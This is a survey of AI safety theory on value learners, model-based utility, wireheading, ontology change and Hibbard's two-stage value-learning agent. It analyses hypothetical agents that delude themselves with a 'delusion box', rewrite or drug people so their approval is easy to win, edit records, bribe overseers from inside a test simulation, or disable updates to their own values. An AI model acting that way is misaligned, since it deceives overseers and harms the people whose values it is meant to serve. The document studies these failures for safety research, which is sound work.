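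Suppose a robot has to serve a guest either tea or coffee and considers the guest equally likely to want each. The pool contains one utility function for each preference. Both give 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and both subtract 0.1 if the robot asks a question. If the robot serves either drink at once, the expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If it asks first and the guest answers truthfully, it will know which function is right and can serve the right drink, so the expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The robot will therefore ask, although neither function assigns any value to asking.

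The robot asks only because P₂ depends on the complete history, including the guest's future answer. If it scored its plans with its present beliefs instead, asking and then serving the drink the guest names would be worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.4, less than the 0.5 for serving at once, so the robot would not ask. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Under the drone's current mixture of utility functions, the two places are equally good, so it would not give up even a little utility to find out where the customer is.

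The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is under P₂. If the guest names the right drink with probability q, asking is worth q − 0.1, so the robot asks only if q is above 0.6. If the designers choose a P₂ under which answers aren't evidence about the right drink, the robot never asks and serves a drink at random.

In a footnote, Dewey adds that a value learner cannot purposefully shift the probability of a utility function. The robot expects the guest's answer to make it certain, but it can't expect the answer to favour tea. The probability of the tea function has a 50% chance of rising to 1 and a 50% chance of falling to 0, so its expected value is still 0.5. If the claim holds in general, an agent could not steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Whether it holds depends on P₂, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, later worked out conditions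 under which some agents do have a motive to steer their learning.

### One function again

*Value learners & wireheading* points out that the inner sum, ΣP₂(U | H)U(H), depends only on the history, so it is itself a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated U. It has the same reason to protect its goal, and it can't wirehead in the traditional way, because the change in its beliefs about U is an abstract calculation, not a physical register it could overwrite.

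But the value learner needs the same knowledge about its sensors. P₂ has to distinguish a guest who says "tea" from a recording of the word that the robot plays to its own microphone. Learning moves the problem of sensor reliability from U into P₂.

The post also describes a problem that may arise when designers approximate the rule, as they must. An agent that looks only N steps ahead will want to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, N − 2 at the one after, and so on, because a later self with a full N-step horizon would work towards a date that the present agent does not care about. A reply under the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later, the hedonist will care about the repayment and stop enjoying the money, so the present hedonist would like to prevent that change of outlook.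 The ideal value learner avoids this conflict by always looking ahead to the same final moment.

### What counts as evidence about values

Dewey's paper does not specify P₂, the probability of each utility function given the agent's observations. Everitt and Hutter consider the proposal "speculative or vague" for this reason. In their comparison of ways to control an agent, they answer "depends" when asking whether a value learner is easy to control and whether it avoids wireheading, because designers have yet to specify this probability.

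The draft's abstract concluded that value learners are in some ways less demanding to design than the alternatives. That is true in the sense that designers don't need to know the right utility function, but they do need to know how evidence bears on it, and the concrete suggestions so far show how difficult that is. Welch proposed putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their internal reward signals to robots, which would maximize some combination of those signals. He regarded this as one form of Dewey's value learner, but saw at once that robots could block the signals or fake them.

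Evidence from people's explicit judgements has a similar weakness. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an AI that must flag every picture of a 9 in a collection of handwritten digits. People correct its mistakes, and the corrections determine its future utility function. If the AI scores its actions by that future function, it might press a magic button that rewrites human brains so that people approve of whatever it flags. The post suggests that the AI should predict the corrections with a model in which its actions have no effect on them, but concedes that using this false model seems like "weird doublethink".

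*Embedded Agency* places the difficulty even earlier, because an agent that learns from people must first identify them. An object recognizer that is only good on average may accept things that are not people, and an agent that can produce such things could still end up wireheading. The agent could also identify people correctly and then give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, so that their preferences are easy to satisfy. To rule this out, designers would have to decide whether preferences that the agent has caused count as evidence of what people value. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values hampers the design of such agents, and proposes a definition based on how the brain represents what is valuable.

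## Utility functions over a learned world model: Hibbard, 2012

Dewey's fixed utility function must contain from the start all the knowledge needed to tell real evidence of success from faked evidence. In a journal paper written soon afterwards, Hibbard lets the agent learn this knowledge instead. The agent first learns a model of its environment, including how its own sensors work, and then computes its utility from the states of that model. Hibbard calls this a model-based utility function.

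The idea came from introspection. Hibbard can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from these beliefs. A film on television would show him events that aren't happening, but he knows that it is a film, so it wouldn't change his beliefs about the dogs. An agent that evaluated its goals in the same way should have little reason to use a delusion box.

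### From history to model to utility

Hutter's agent keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent settles on one, which may include chance events, so that a single program can describe a partly random world. His examples use dynamic Bayesian networks, which are lists of rules that compute each variable from other variables, usually those of the previous moment, in some cases only with a given probability. After history h, the agent adopts the most probable program:

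$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. The prior ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), as in Hutter's model. In the paper's illustration, q prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. The observations 1, 0, 1 then have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125. If a program for a fair coin is five bits shorter than q, it has 32 times the prior weight, so the agent adopts that program. But after 30 observations of which 24 are 1, the history is about 320 times as probable under q as under the fair coin, and the agent switches to q.

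The next step computes utility from the adopted program. Let z be a possible history of the program's internal states, and let u_q be a function that scores h and z together. The utility of h is the average score, weighted by how probable each z is:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

If the score is 1 when a bridge stands and 0 when it doesn't, this sum is the probability that the bridge stands, given everything the agent has done and seen.

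Dewey's early draft had a sum of nearly the same form, but nobody had explained how the agent would judge its sensors. In Hibbard's proposal, the agent does this using the learned program. An agent that has learned what liquid nitrogen does to a thermometer will use that fact when it works out whether the planet has cooled.

The argument depends on h including the agent's actions. If the agent has told the delusion box to print a picture of a bridge, it can tell that the picture isn't evidence of a bridge only from its record of that action. Hibbard's conclusion doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's because the utility function of their goal-seeking agent ignores actions.

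No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so Hibbard proposes searching a finite set of programs or accepting a good program rather than the best one. With either change, and a matching procedure that always halts, an ordinary computer could calculate the whole utility function, whereas it cannot calculate AIXI's sum over all programs.

### A hidden variable in a seven-step cycle

The paper's first toy world has three variables, s, r and v, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). They change by these rules:

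- s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1} with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01
- r_t = s_{t−1}
- v_t = r_{t−1}

The operation xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. As long as the rare reversal doesn't happen, the variables repeat a cycle of seven configurations:

| Step | s | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
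| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only other configuration, all zeros, stays the same until a reversal changes it. From a configuration in the cycle, a reversal usually moves the world to a different point in the cycle.

The agent cannot influence s, r or v. It has two observation variables, o and p, which normally show s and v, so it never sees r directly. It also has a delusion box. If it sets an action variable b to 1, o and p show whatever values it chooses. Its goal is to score 1 by setting another action variable, a, equal to r.

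At first the agent knows none of these rules. During a long training period, a separate utility function motivates it to learn them. Two binary variables have only four combinations, so a cycle of seven requires at least one more variable. If the agent blinds itself for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle has usually continued without losing its place, so something other than o and p must store the position. Hibbard wrote a program that tested 1,458 candidates of the shortest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. A coincidence could still mislead the agent, for instance if the reversals occurred mostly when it set a to 1, so Hibbard claims only that the agent is very likely to learn the right model.

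After training, the agent's utility is the probability that its guess about r is right. With the box off, it can always be certain, because r_t = s_{t−1} and it only has to repeat the value of s it saw one step earlier.

Suppose the agent blinds itself for one step. It misses one value of s and has to calculate it from what it saw before, which gives the right value with probability 0.99. The guess that depends on this value is therefore worth 0.99 instead of 1. If the agent then looks again, the following guess is worth 1, so a single blind step loses 0.01 in total. Longer blindness loses more, because each missed reversal can make several later calculations wrong. After 100 consecutive blind steps, the agent's guess is right with a probability of about 0.66, and this continues to fall towards 0.5.

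The agent gets nothing in return for these losses. The box changes o and p, but the score depends on r, which the box can't affect. The agent therefore leaves the box off.

### A visible variable in a four-step cycle

In the other toy world, the agent values the same variable that it observes, so it would be easy to confuse the variable with the observation. The variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, while two hidden variables count the steps. The single observation variable o shows s unless the agent turns on the box and chooses what o shows. The agent scores 1 when its previous action a_{t−1} equals s_t, so its task is to predict s.

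On three of every four steps, the next value of s is the same as the current one and the agent predicts it with certainty. On the remaining step it has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Its average score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If it stays blind, it never learns any of the values and scores 0.5.

The 0.875 figure assumes that the agent sees the current value of s before it acts. In the paper's general framework, the agent acts first and observes afterwards, so it must predict two steps ahead. A new random value then intervenes half the time, and the average falls to (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75, which is still better than the agent would do without looking.

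If the agent instead scored 1 when its previous action equaled the observation o, it could turn on the box, make o repeat its own action and score 1 on every step. It would score less by predicting o without the box, so it would delude itself, as Ring and Orseau predicted. The two goals differ only in whether the score uses o or the s in the agent's model.

In Hibbard's example, each value of s lasts four steps, so the agent needs to look only once per value and could blind itself for the other three steps without doing any worse. The drop from 0.875 to 0.5 therefore overstates the agent's reason to keep looking, because Hibbard's comparison rules out only permanent blindness.

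### Describing things the agent has yet to discover

Designers write the utility function before the agent has a model, so they cannot refer to s or r by name and must supply a description, which Hibbard calls a specification. After training, the agent searches its model for something that fits the description. In the seven-step world the description is, in effect, "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent finds r. In the four-step world it is "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent finds s.

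Whether this is necessary, or even possible, depends on what the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model and define the utility function on it directly. If they know a good deal but could never write down a full model, as with the physical world, they need specifications. If they know nothing, they cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that other designs would do no better in that last case. Nobody could choose a sensible function of observations for a completely unknown world, and designers who know that a reward signal accurately reflects what the agent should do already know something important about the environment.

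For agents in the physical world, Hibbard suggests using text, images, sounds or tables of numbers as specifications. These could identify particular people, a company's debts, a country's inflation rate or the concentration of a pollutant. For example, utility could be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do this, citing research on recognizing people and objects, but leaves out the details. Much of the difficulty of specifying a goal therefore lies in designing this algorithm.

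Hibbard's agent has a fixed description of its goal and has to learn what the description refers to, whereas Dewey's value learner is uncertain about which utility function is right.

### How far the examples generalize

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. The examples also favour his case, because in both the agent has to guess a hidden value and needs information to do so, whereas people would usually want an agent to change something in the world.

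If an agent values a standing bridge and gives a 10% probability to there being one, its expected utility is 0.1. Looking doesn't change this expectation, because the probability has a 10% chance of rising to 1 and a 90% chance of falling to 0. If the agent instead makes the box print a picture of a bridge, it learns nothing and its expected utility stays at 0.1, so it gains nothing from the fake picture. The same reasoning applies to any goal defined on the model's states, provided that the agent uses one fixed model both to predict its observations and to interpret them. If the agent can influence which model it ends up with, it might still cheat, a problem that later work calls belief tampering. Orseau had suspected that knowledge might be the only worthwhile goal that an agent can't fake, but this argument gives good reason to think there are others.

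But in this example, a genuine look also has no value unless the agent can use what it sees, for instance by building the bridge if it is missing. Hibbard's general explanation is that agents with model-based utility functions must make their estimates more accurate to maximize utility, but this is true only when better estimates lead to better actions.

Hibbard points out that the incentive to observe also disappears in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned. If the 0.99 in the seven-step world were 1, the agent could calculate every future value of r and would be indifferent between observing and being blind. But a blind agent won't notice if its model is wrong. Relying on a single program makes this worse, because an agent that has adopted one deterministic program gives no weight to being mistaken, whereas an agent that still considered several programs possible would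 want to find out which was true. As a partial remedy, Hibbard suggests returning to the training utility function from time to time, perhaps when predictions become less accurate.

In a 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that the approach requires an accurate model, but observes that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

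Matching can fail even if the model is accurate. If the seven-step world had contained no unobserved variable, or several, Hibbard's agent would have failed or continued learning to look for a match. A confident match to the wrong thing could be worse. If the agent in the four-step world had never tried the box during training, it would have had little evidence that s and o were different, and it might have taken "the variable that is observed" to be o. Once it discovered the box, it would delude itself and score 1 on every step. Similarly, an agent that matched John Smith's health to his medical records could satisfy its goal by editing them.

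### When the agent replaces its model

A correct match can also be lost when the agent improves its model. Hibbard expects real agents to keep learning and accepts that the match between specification and model may change, but the paper gives no rule for keeping the goal the same. De Blanc, at the Singularity Institute, had already addressed this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects its model contains, a utility function defined on the old ontology may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent then faces an ontological crisis.

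Suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. AIXI never has this problem because its reward is part of its input and stays the same whatever model it uses. de Blanc finds that solution unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of agents that revise their causal models, similarly avoids translating goals between models. It treats utility as a special variable and suggests that the agent can always determine that variable's value, which makes utility rather like a reward.

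de Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for a function φ that translates every state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U scores the old states, then U∘φ, which translates first and scores afterwards, gives scores for the new states.

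To find φ, the method also uses a translation in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar observations. The best pair of translations minimizes the total mismatch:

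$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over all states.

de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends with the ends. It matched the new middle position with each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore receives a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one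 would hope.

The goal was easy because the agent can recognize the right end by sight. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same φ would have given a utility of 1 to the second position and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether the middle one should get any. The translation also loses information. Translating the new middle position into the old model and back returns the same position with a probability of only 0.28.

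The paper describes its method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. *How Toy Models of Ontology Changes Can Be Misleading* objects to the use of such small examples. It considers an agent that makes diamonds and has only ever encountered carbon-12 atoms. When the agent obtains carbon-13, it could treat the new atoms in several ways. The structure of its two models can't determine whether a carbon-13 diamond should count, because that depends on what people wanted diamonds for.

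*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translation more generally. Its linear ontology translation is a linear function that computes one belief model's features from another's. A utility defined on the first model's features can then be applied to the second model by computing those features, but the definition doesn't guarantee that such a function exists.

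### Concepts that survive a change of model

In practice, different minds often seem to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) note that small children learn new words from a few examples, that neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognize, and that different networks largely converge on similar internal representations. This is encouraging for specifications like Hibbard's, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will reappear in a new model.

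Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so anyone who knew its value could learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The paper proves that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent.

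Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's variable, must pass through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets the conditions. Any moderately large part of the gas gives almost the same estimate, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one part provides almost no information about a distant part. A goal about temperature could therefore survive de Blanc's change from classical to quantum physics, provided both models make the same predictions about two such parts.

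The variable r in the seven-step world meets the conditions exactly. With the box off, the agent sees the value of r_t in o one step earlier and in p one step later. Any model that predicts both observations correctly, and uses a hidden variable to explain why they agree, must contain r in some form. Hibbard's "unobserved" variable is therefore unusually easy to find again in a new model.

Even when the new model contains the right concept, the agent's goal still has to refer to it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that an AI meant to pursue human values must connect its own utility to the concepts those values are framed in, not just record what those concepts are.

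The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions, which is a serious limitation. It tolerates small errors in the other conditions, but in the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a commenter replying on behalf of the two authors concedes that it doesn't always tolerate small differences in prediction. Yet an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better. The two corridor models, for instance, predict different numbers of steps from one end to the other. A reader in the same discussion adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine, and the commenter accepts this too.

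Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to models with many hidden variables, each attached to the observations it influences. A model is perfectly condensed if, for every set of observations, the hidden variables attached to any of them contain no more information than the observations themselves. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain that two perfectly condensed models must agree on each concept, if a concept means a variable together with the more general variables above it. The agreement between natural latents is a special case. However, perfect condensation is very demanding because each observation alone must determine every hidden variable that influences it.

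Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) relaxes this condition, but its main example, in which each observation is a sum of rolls of biased dice, is one Eisenstat calls rather artificial. Ordinary scenes are harder for the theory to handle. A model of a tree might have one variable for its rough shape and others for its branches, but an observer can't judge the shape well without seeing the branches, so the theory can't cleanly separate large features from small ones. For some systems of this kind, such as a random walk, Eisenstat expects a looser correspondence, in which a few variables of one model together determine each variable of the other. That could be enough to carry over a utility function, because the agent only needs to calculate the old variables from the new ones.

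## A two-stage agent that learns human values: Hibbard, 2012

The agents in Hibbard's journal paper had simple goals, such as guessing a hidden variable. A powerful agent would need a goal acceptable to people, and a learned model of the world does not by itself provide one. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard's AGI-12 paper that won the Turing Prize, proposes taking the goal from human values. People are part of the world, so a good enough model of it will include what they value.

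### The chicken-and-egg problem

There is evidence that people can't accurately write down their values, which is the obvious alternative to having an agent learn them. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Louie Helm reviewed the psychological research in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. In one experiment, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it.

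Hibbard compares the problem of giving AI human values to machine translation. Programs that followed rules written by linguists translated poorly, while programs that learned from large samples of real language did better. A machine might likewise learn human values statistically, but only if it were very good at learning. Learning these values therefore requires powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has them. Without them, even an AI that computes the digits of pi might destroy humanity to get more computing power.

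Hibbard's solution divides the work between two agents. The first learns about the world but doesn't act, and the second acts on a utility function computed from what the first has learned.

### A first agent that only learns

The first-stage agent's only task is to find the program q that best explains an interaction history h₀. As in the journal paper, a program's score is P(h₀ | q)ρ(q), but the prior ρ(q) of an n-bit program is now 4⁻ⁿ. Hibbard proves that a computer can always find the best program in finite time if the programs use limited memory. One candidate is a table that lists the observations in h₀. It reproduces the history with certainty, so it scores 4⁻ⁿ if it is n bits long. Any longer program scores less, even if it fits perfectly, so the computer need only check programs of up to n bits. There are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ of these, so the search is far too slow to be practical.

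The agent needs a history that contains actions to learn to predict their effects. The first agent must not act, so Hibbard has many "surrogate" agents act in its place. Each surrogate is a safe AI of human-level ability that talks with people and works independently of the others. The first agent watches people, their interactions with the surrogates, and physical objects for a period set by the designers, and then reports its model.

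Hibbard's Proposition 2 states that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The agent's implicit goal is a high value of P(h₀ | q)ρ(q), which depends only on the program q and the history h₀. The history is complete before the search begins, so no report can change it, and the agent can score highly only by finding the best program. The agent also doesn't predict how people will use its report, so it can't choose a report for its effects. Hibbard admits that this may seem obvious but thinks it is worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

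The proof is about a mathematical function, so it doesn't rule out faults in the machine that computes it or harm from what people do with the model. It also assumes the surrogates are available, although they must be human-level and safe before anyone has solved the problem of safe AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* offers the partial defence that each surrogate talks to only one person and never to another surrogate, so none can build a model of society and become as dangerous as a system that has one. But surrogates with the same design could make the same mistake in millions of separate conversations.

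The surrogates also limit what the model can learn. They act as human-level AI systems would, mostly through conversation, whereas the second agent may be able to reorganize an economy or alter a brain. A program could explain every recorded conversation perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of those larger actions.

### Asking modelled people about the future

The second-stage agent acts in the world without surrogates. To evaluate a possible future, it runs the environment model forward and asks each modelled person, in ordinary language, to score that future between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so the same person may give different answers in different runs. The agent takes the probability-weighted average of the answers that arrive within a time limit. If a modelled person answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers 0.4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise fails to answer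 in time, the score is (0.54 + 0.08)/0.8 = 0.775.

This method has two advantages over a written list of values. The modelled person judges a vast number of particular futures, most of which the real person would never think of. The designers also don't have to understand how the program represents a person, because the agent only has to talk to the model. In the book, models of parents or guardians answer for people who can't judge for themselves, such as young children.

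### Present and future values

Hibbard first considers having people score each possible future as the people they would be in that future, but finds a serious fault. Suppose that real help would lead a person to score life at 0.7, while brain surgery that made the person delighted with anything would lead to a score of 1. The agent would choose the surgery. Dewey had found the same fault in reward maximizers, and here the person's judgement takes the place of the reward.

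Let z₀ be the state of the world when the second agent starts work, z′ a possible future, and u_d(x, y) the score that person d, as they are in x, gives to y. Hibbard's remedy replaces u_d(z′, z′) with u_d(z₀, z′). The person as they are today might then give a score of 0.05 to the future in which a surgeon has altered them. The agent can no longer gain by changing people's values, because it uses only the values they had before it acted.

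To obtain this score, the agent needs two copies of the environment model, one at z₀ and one at z′. It connects them so that the modelled present-day person can interactively explore the sights and sounds of the future world before scoring it. The agent doesn't know z₀ exactly, so it averages over the possibilities. The designers fix the list of people at the start, since otherwise the agent could create new people who were easy to please. People born later count only as much as those on the list care about them.

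Fixing the values removes the agent's incentive to change the judges, but it could still gain by misleading them. The modelled person explores the future only briefly, and sees it through the model's versions of the agent's sensors. A future in which the agent had staged pleasant scenes in front of those sensors could score well even if life elsewhere was miserable. This would be the delusion box again, because the score would depend on observations instead of the state of the world. The book says an alternative would be to extract people's values from the model some other way, but that nobody knows how.

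### Combining the scores

The utility of a future is an average over the people on the list, D₀, after a function f has adjusted each score:

$$u_0(z') = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_d(z_0, z')\big)$$

Hibbard requires f to rise throughout but to rise more slowly at higher scores, so that the agent gains more by helping people whose scores are low. The square root behaves in this way, although its slope is infinite at 0. Take two people and two possible futures:

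| Scores | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | (0.316 + 0.949)/2 = 0.632 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.707 + 0.707)/2 = 0.707 |

Under a plain average the futures are equally good, but with the square root the agent prefers the equal one. It would even accept a somewhat lower average score for equality, since two scores of 0.4 are worth exactly as much as scores of 0.1 and 0.9.

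The protection is limited, however. If 95 people score a future at 1 and five score it at 0, the average of the square roots is 0.95. If all 100 score it at 0.9, the average is 0.949. The agent would therefore sacrifice the five for a modest benefit to everyone else. A function that rose more steeply at low scores would protect them better, but the theory doesn't determine how steep it should be.

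In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard also considers the opposite extreme, maximizing the lowest score, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Hibbard rejects it partly because one inconsolable person could keep the minimum low whatever the agent did. He gives people who have died a score of 0 instead of removing them from the average, because otherwise the agent could raise the average by letting the least satisfied people die.

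This assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same for everyone. Hibbard compares the common scale to the principle of one person, one vote, but accepts that there is no rigorous basis for adding up subjective scores. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he called the function f "a hack" that seemed to have no good theoretical replacement.

### Would the agent cause human extinction?

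Hibbard can't prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he claims that it would not cause human extinction as a means to its goal. He argues that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the agent's utility function will too. Since the agent acts only to increase utility, it won't take people's resources if this would wipe them out. He makes the same claim for anything else that a large majority abhors.

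If the model is accurate, this works for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but it doesn't work for risks. Suppose a cautious plan has a utility of 0.6 at every step, while an ambitious one has 0.9 if it succeeds and causes extinction, with a utility of 0, if it fails. The agent prefers the ambitious plan whenever the probability of failure is below one third. The modelled people score only outcomes, so they can't object to the risk itself. The agent would be more careful if people scored all ordinary futures close to 1, because it would then gain little by gambling, but the scoring procedure doesn't guarantee such scores.

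Hibbard had tried out the argument earlier in 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, an exchange of letters with Muehlhauser. He at first claimed that every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest value. Muehlhauser replied that most people believe in fates worse than death, and that some, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think painless extinction would be better than the present. Hibbard answered that people prefer death mainly under duress, which a powerful AI could relieve, and that Benatar's view doesn't represent human values. But he softened "maximally" to "nearly maximal", and the AGI-12 paper has the softer wording.

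A few people who welcome extinction would make little difference to the average. If one person in a hundred scored extinction at 1 and everyone else at 0, its utility would be 0.01. Muehlhauser's remaining objection, which is more serious, is that a powerful machine would follow its utility function literally, and designers might fail to specify what they meant by "human" or "survive". He added that people would hate many futures without extinction, such as one in which machines had lobotomized everyone.

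### Whether machines will learn values easily

Hibbard and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how difficult the project would be. Hibbard argued that people learn what their friends and relatives value, so a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn them but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He wrote that getting the first superintelligent machine to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

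He also doubted anybody knew what such an instruction meant. It is unclear whether "human" includes infants, people with severe brain injuries or people with heavily enhanced minds. "Values" could mean signals in the brain's reward system or the conclusions people would reach after long reflection. There is also no agreed way to combine the values of different people.

The AGI-12 paper answers each of these questions. Humans are the people on the designers' list, values are the numbers that models of those people output when queried, and f combines them. The agent's motivation comes from this formula, not its intelligence, so the design responds to Muehlhauser's point about motivation. These answers are precise but could still be wrong. The book notes that people's quick judgements can differ from their considered ones, and that recent experience affects both. The formula also has no way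 to remove hatred of other groups, although Hibbard had said in the dialogue that this might require "semantic surgery" on the values the AI learns.

Hibbard worried more about machines that learn the values of a rich and powerful few, and dominate everyone else for that group's benefit, than about machines that fail to learn human values. As the book points out, an owner would only have to replace the equal weights in Hibbard's formula with, for example, weights proportional to each person's shares in the company. Muehlhauser was equally worried about well-meaning builders who underestimate unintended consequences. The two later wrote the article *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), which predicts that people will be unable to monitor the decisions of increasingly independent AI systems.

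In the AGI-12 paper, Hibbard lists further weaknesses of the design. The modelled people only see and hear a future and do not live in it. Real human preferences are too inconsistent to fit a utility function exactly. Nobody has a practical way to compute the definitions. He also calls the design "intrusive and manipulative", since it has to observe everyone closely, but he expects any superhuman AI to be the same.

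### Simulating a design before building it

Without a proof of safety, designers would want to test the agent. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, his other paper at AGI-12, Hibbard proposes testing it inside the environment model that the first-stage agent has learned. The designers run a proposed agent in this simulated world many times and then explore the results, much as meteorologists explore a set of weather forecasts. Hibbard had helped write software for exploring such forecasts. The simulations are meant to show what kind of world the agent would try to bring about, so they need not predict the real future accurately.

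Such a test could expose the fault in scoring by future values, since the designers would see a world full of people surgically altered to be content. But the test would share the first agent's errors. If the model wrongly predicted that the surgery would fail, the simulated agent wouldn't attempt it and the design would look safe.

The tested agent might also work out that it is in a simulation and try to bribe the people watching. It could display a message offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore sets its utility to 0 after a fixed end time and has nobody look at a run until it is complete, so the agent has nothing left to gain when someone reads the offer. The cutoff distorts the agent's behaviour near the end, so the designers should set it later than the period that interests them. Hibbard doesn't claim to have resolved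 these issues completely. He sees the greatest risk in the human users, who may be tempted to let the agent act in the real world on their behalf.

### Values that go out of date

Fixed values protect people from manipulation, but they become outdated. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. People might partly avoid this problem by giving high scores to futures in which their values change through education or experience. In 2019, Hibbard still considered it an open question how present-day people would judge such futures.

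In the AGI-12 paper, Hibbard concludes that the agent should periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function, though he recognizes that this is risky. He and others had proved that certain agents will not change their utility functions. In those proofs, the change is an action that the agent evaluates with its current utility function and rejects. In his design, the change is part of the agent's definition and happens regardless of its value under the current function, so the proofs don't apply.

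The book describes a further problem, an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Suppose that today's values assign one future a utility of 0.9 and another 0.6, and the agent expects next year's values to make it pursue the second. Disabling the update would then gain it 0.3 by today's values. Hibbard regards this as one example of a wider problem. For instance, an agent that maximizes utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

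### Agents that model themselves

Hibbard's later answer grew out of a different difficulty. An agent with limited computing power may need to decide whether to acquire more, but it can't calculate what it would do with resources it doesn't have. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), proposes that it learn from experience instead. After t steps, the agent looks back at each earlier step i and calculates how much utility followed:

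$$V_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later utility less weight, and the denominator makes short and long periods comparable. The agent then fits a model that predicts these values from its history and actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If its results have improved after every hardware upgrade, it can predict, without simulating its more capable self, that another upgrade will help.

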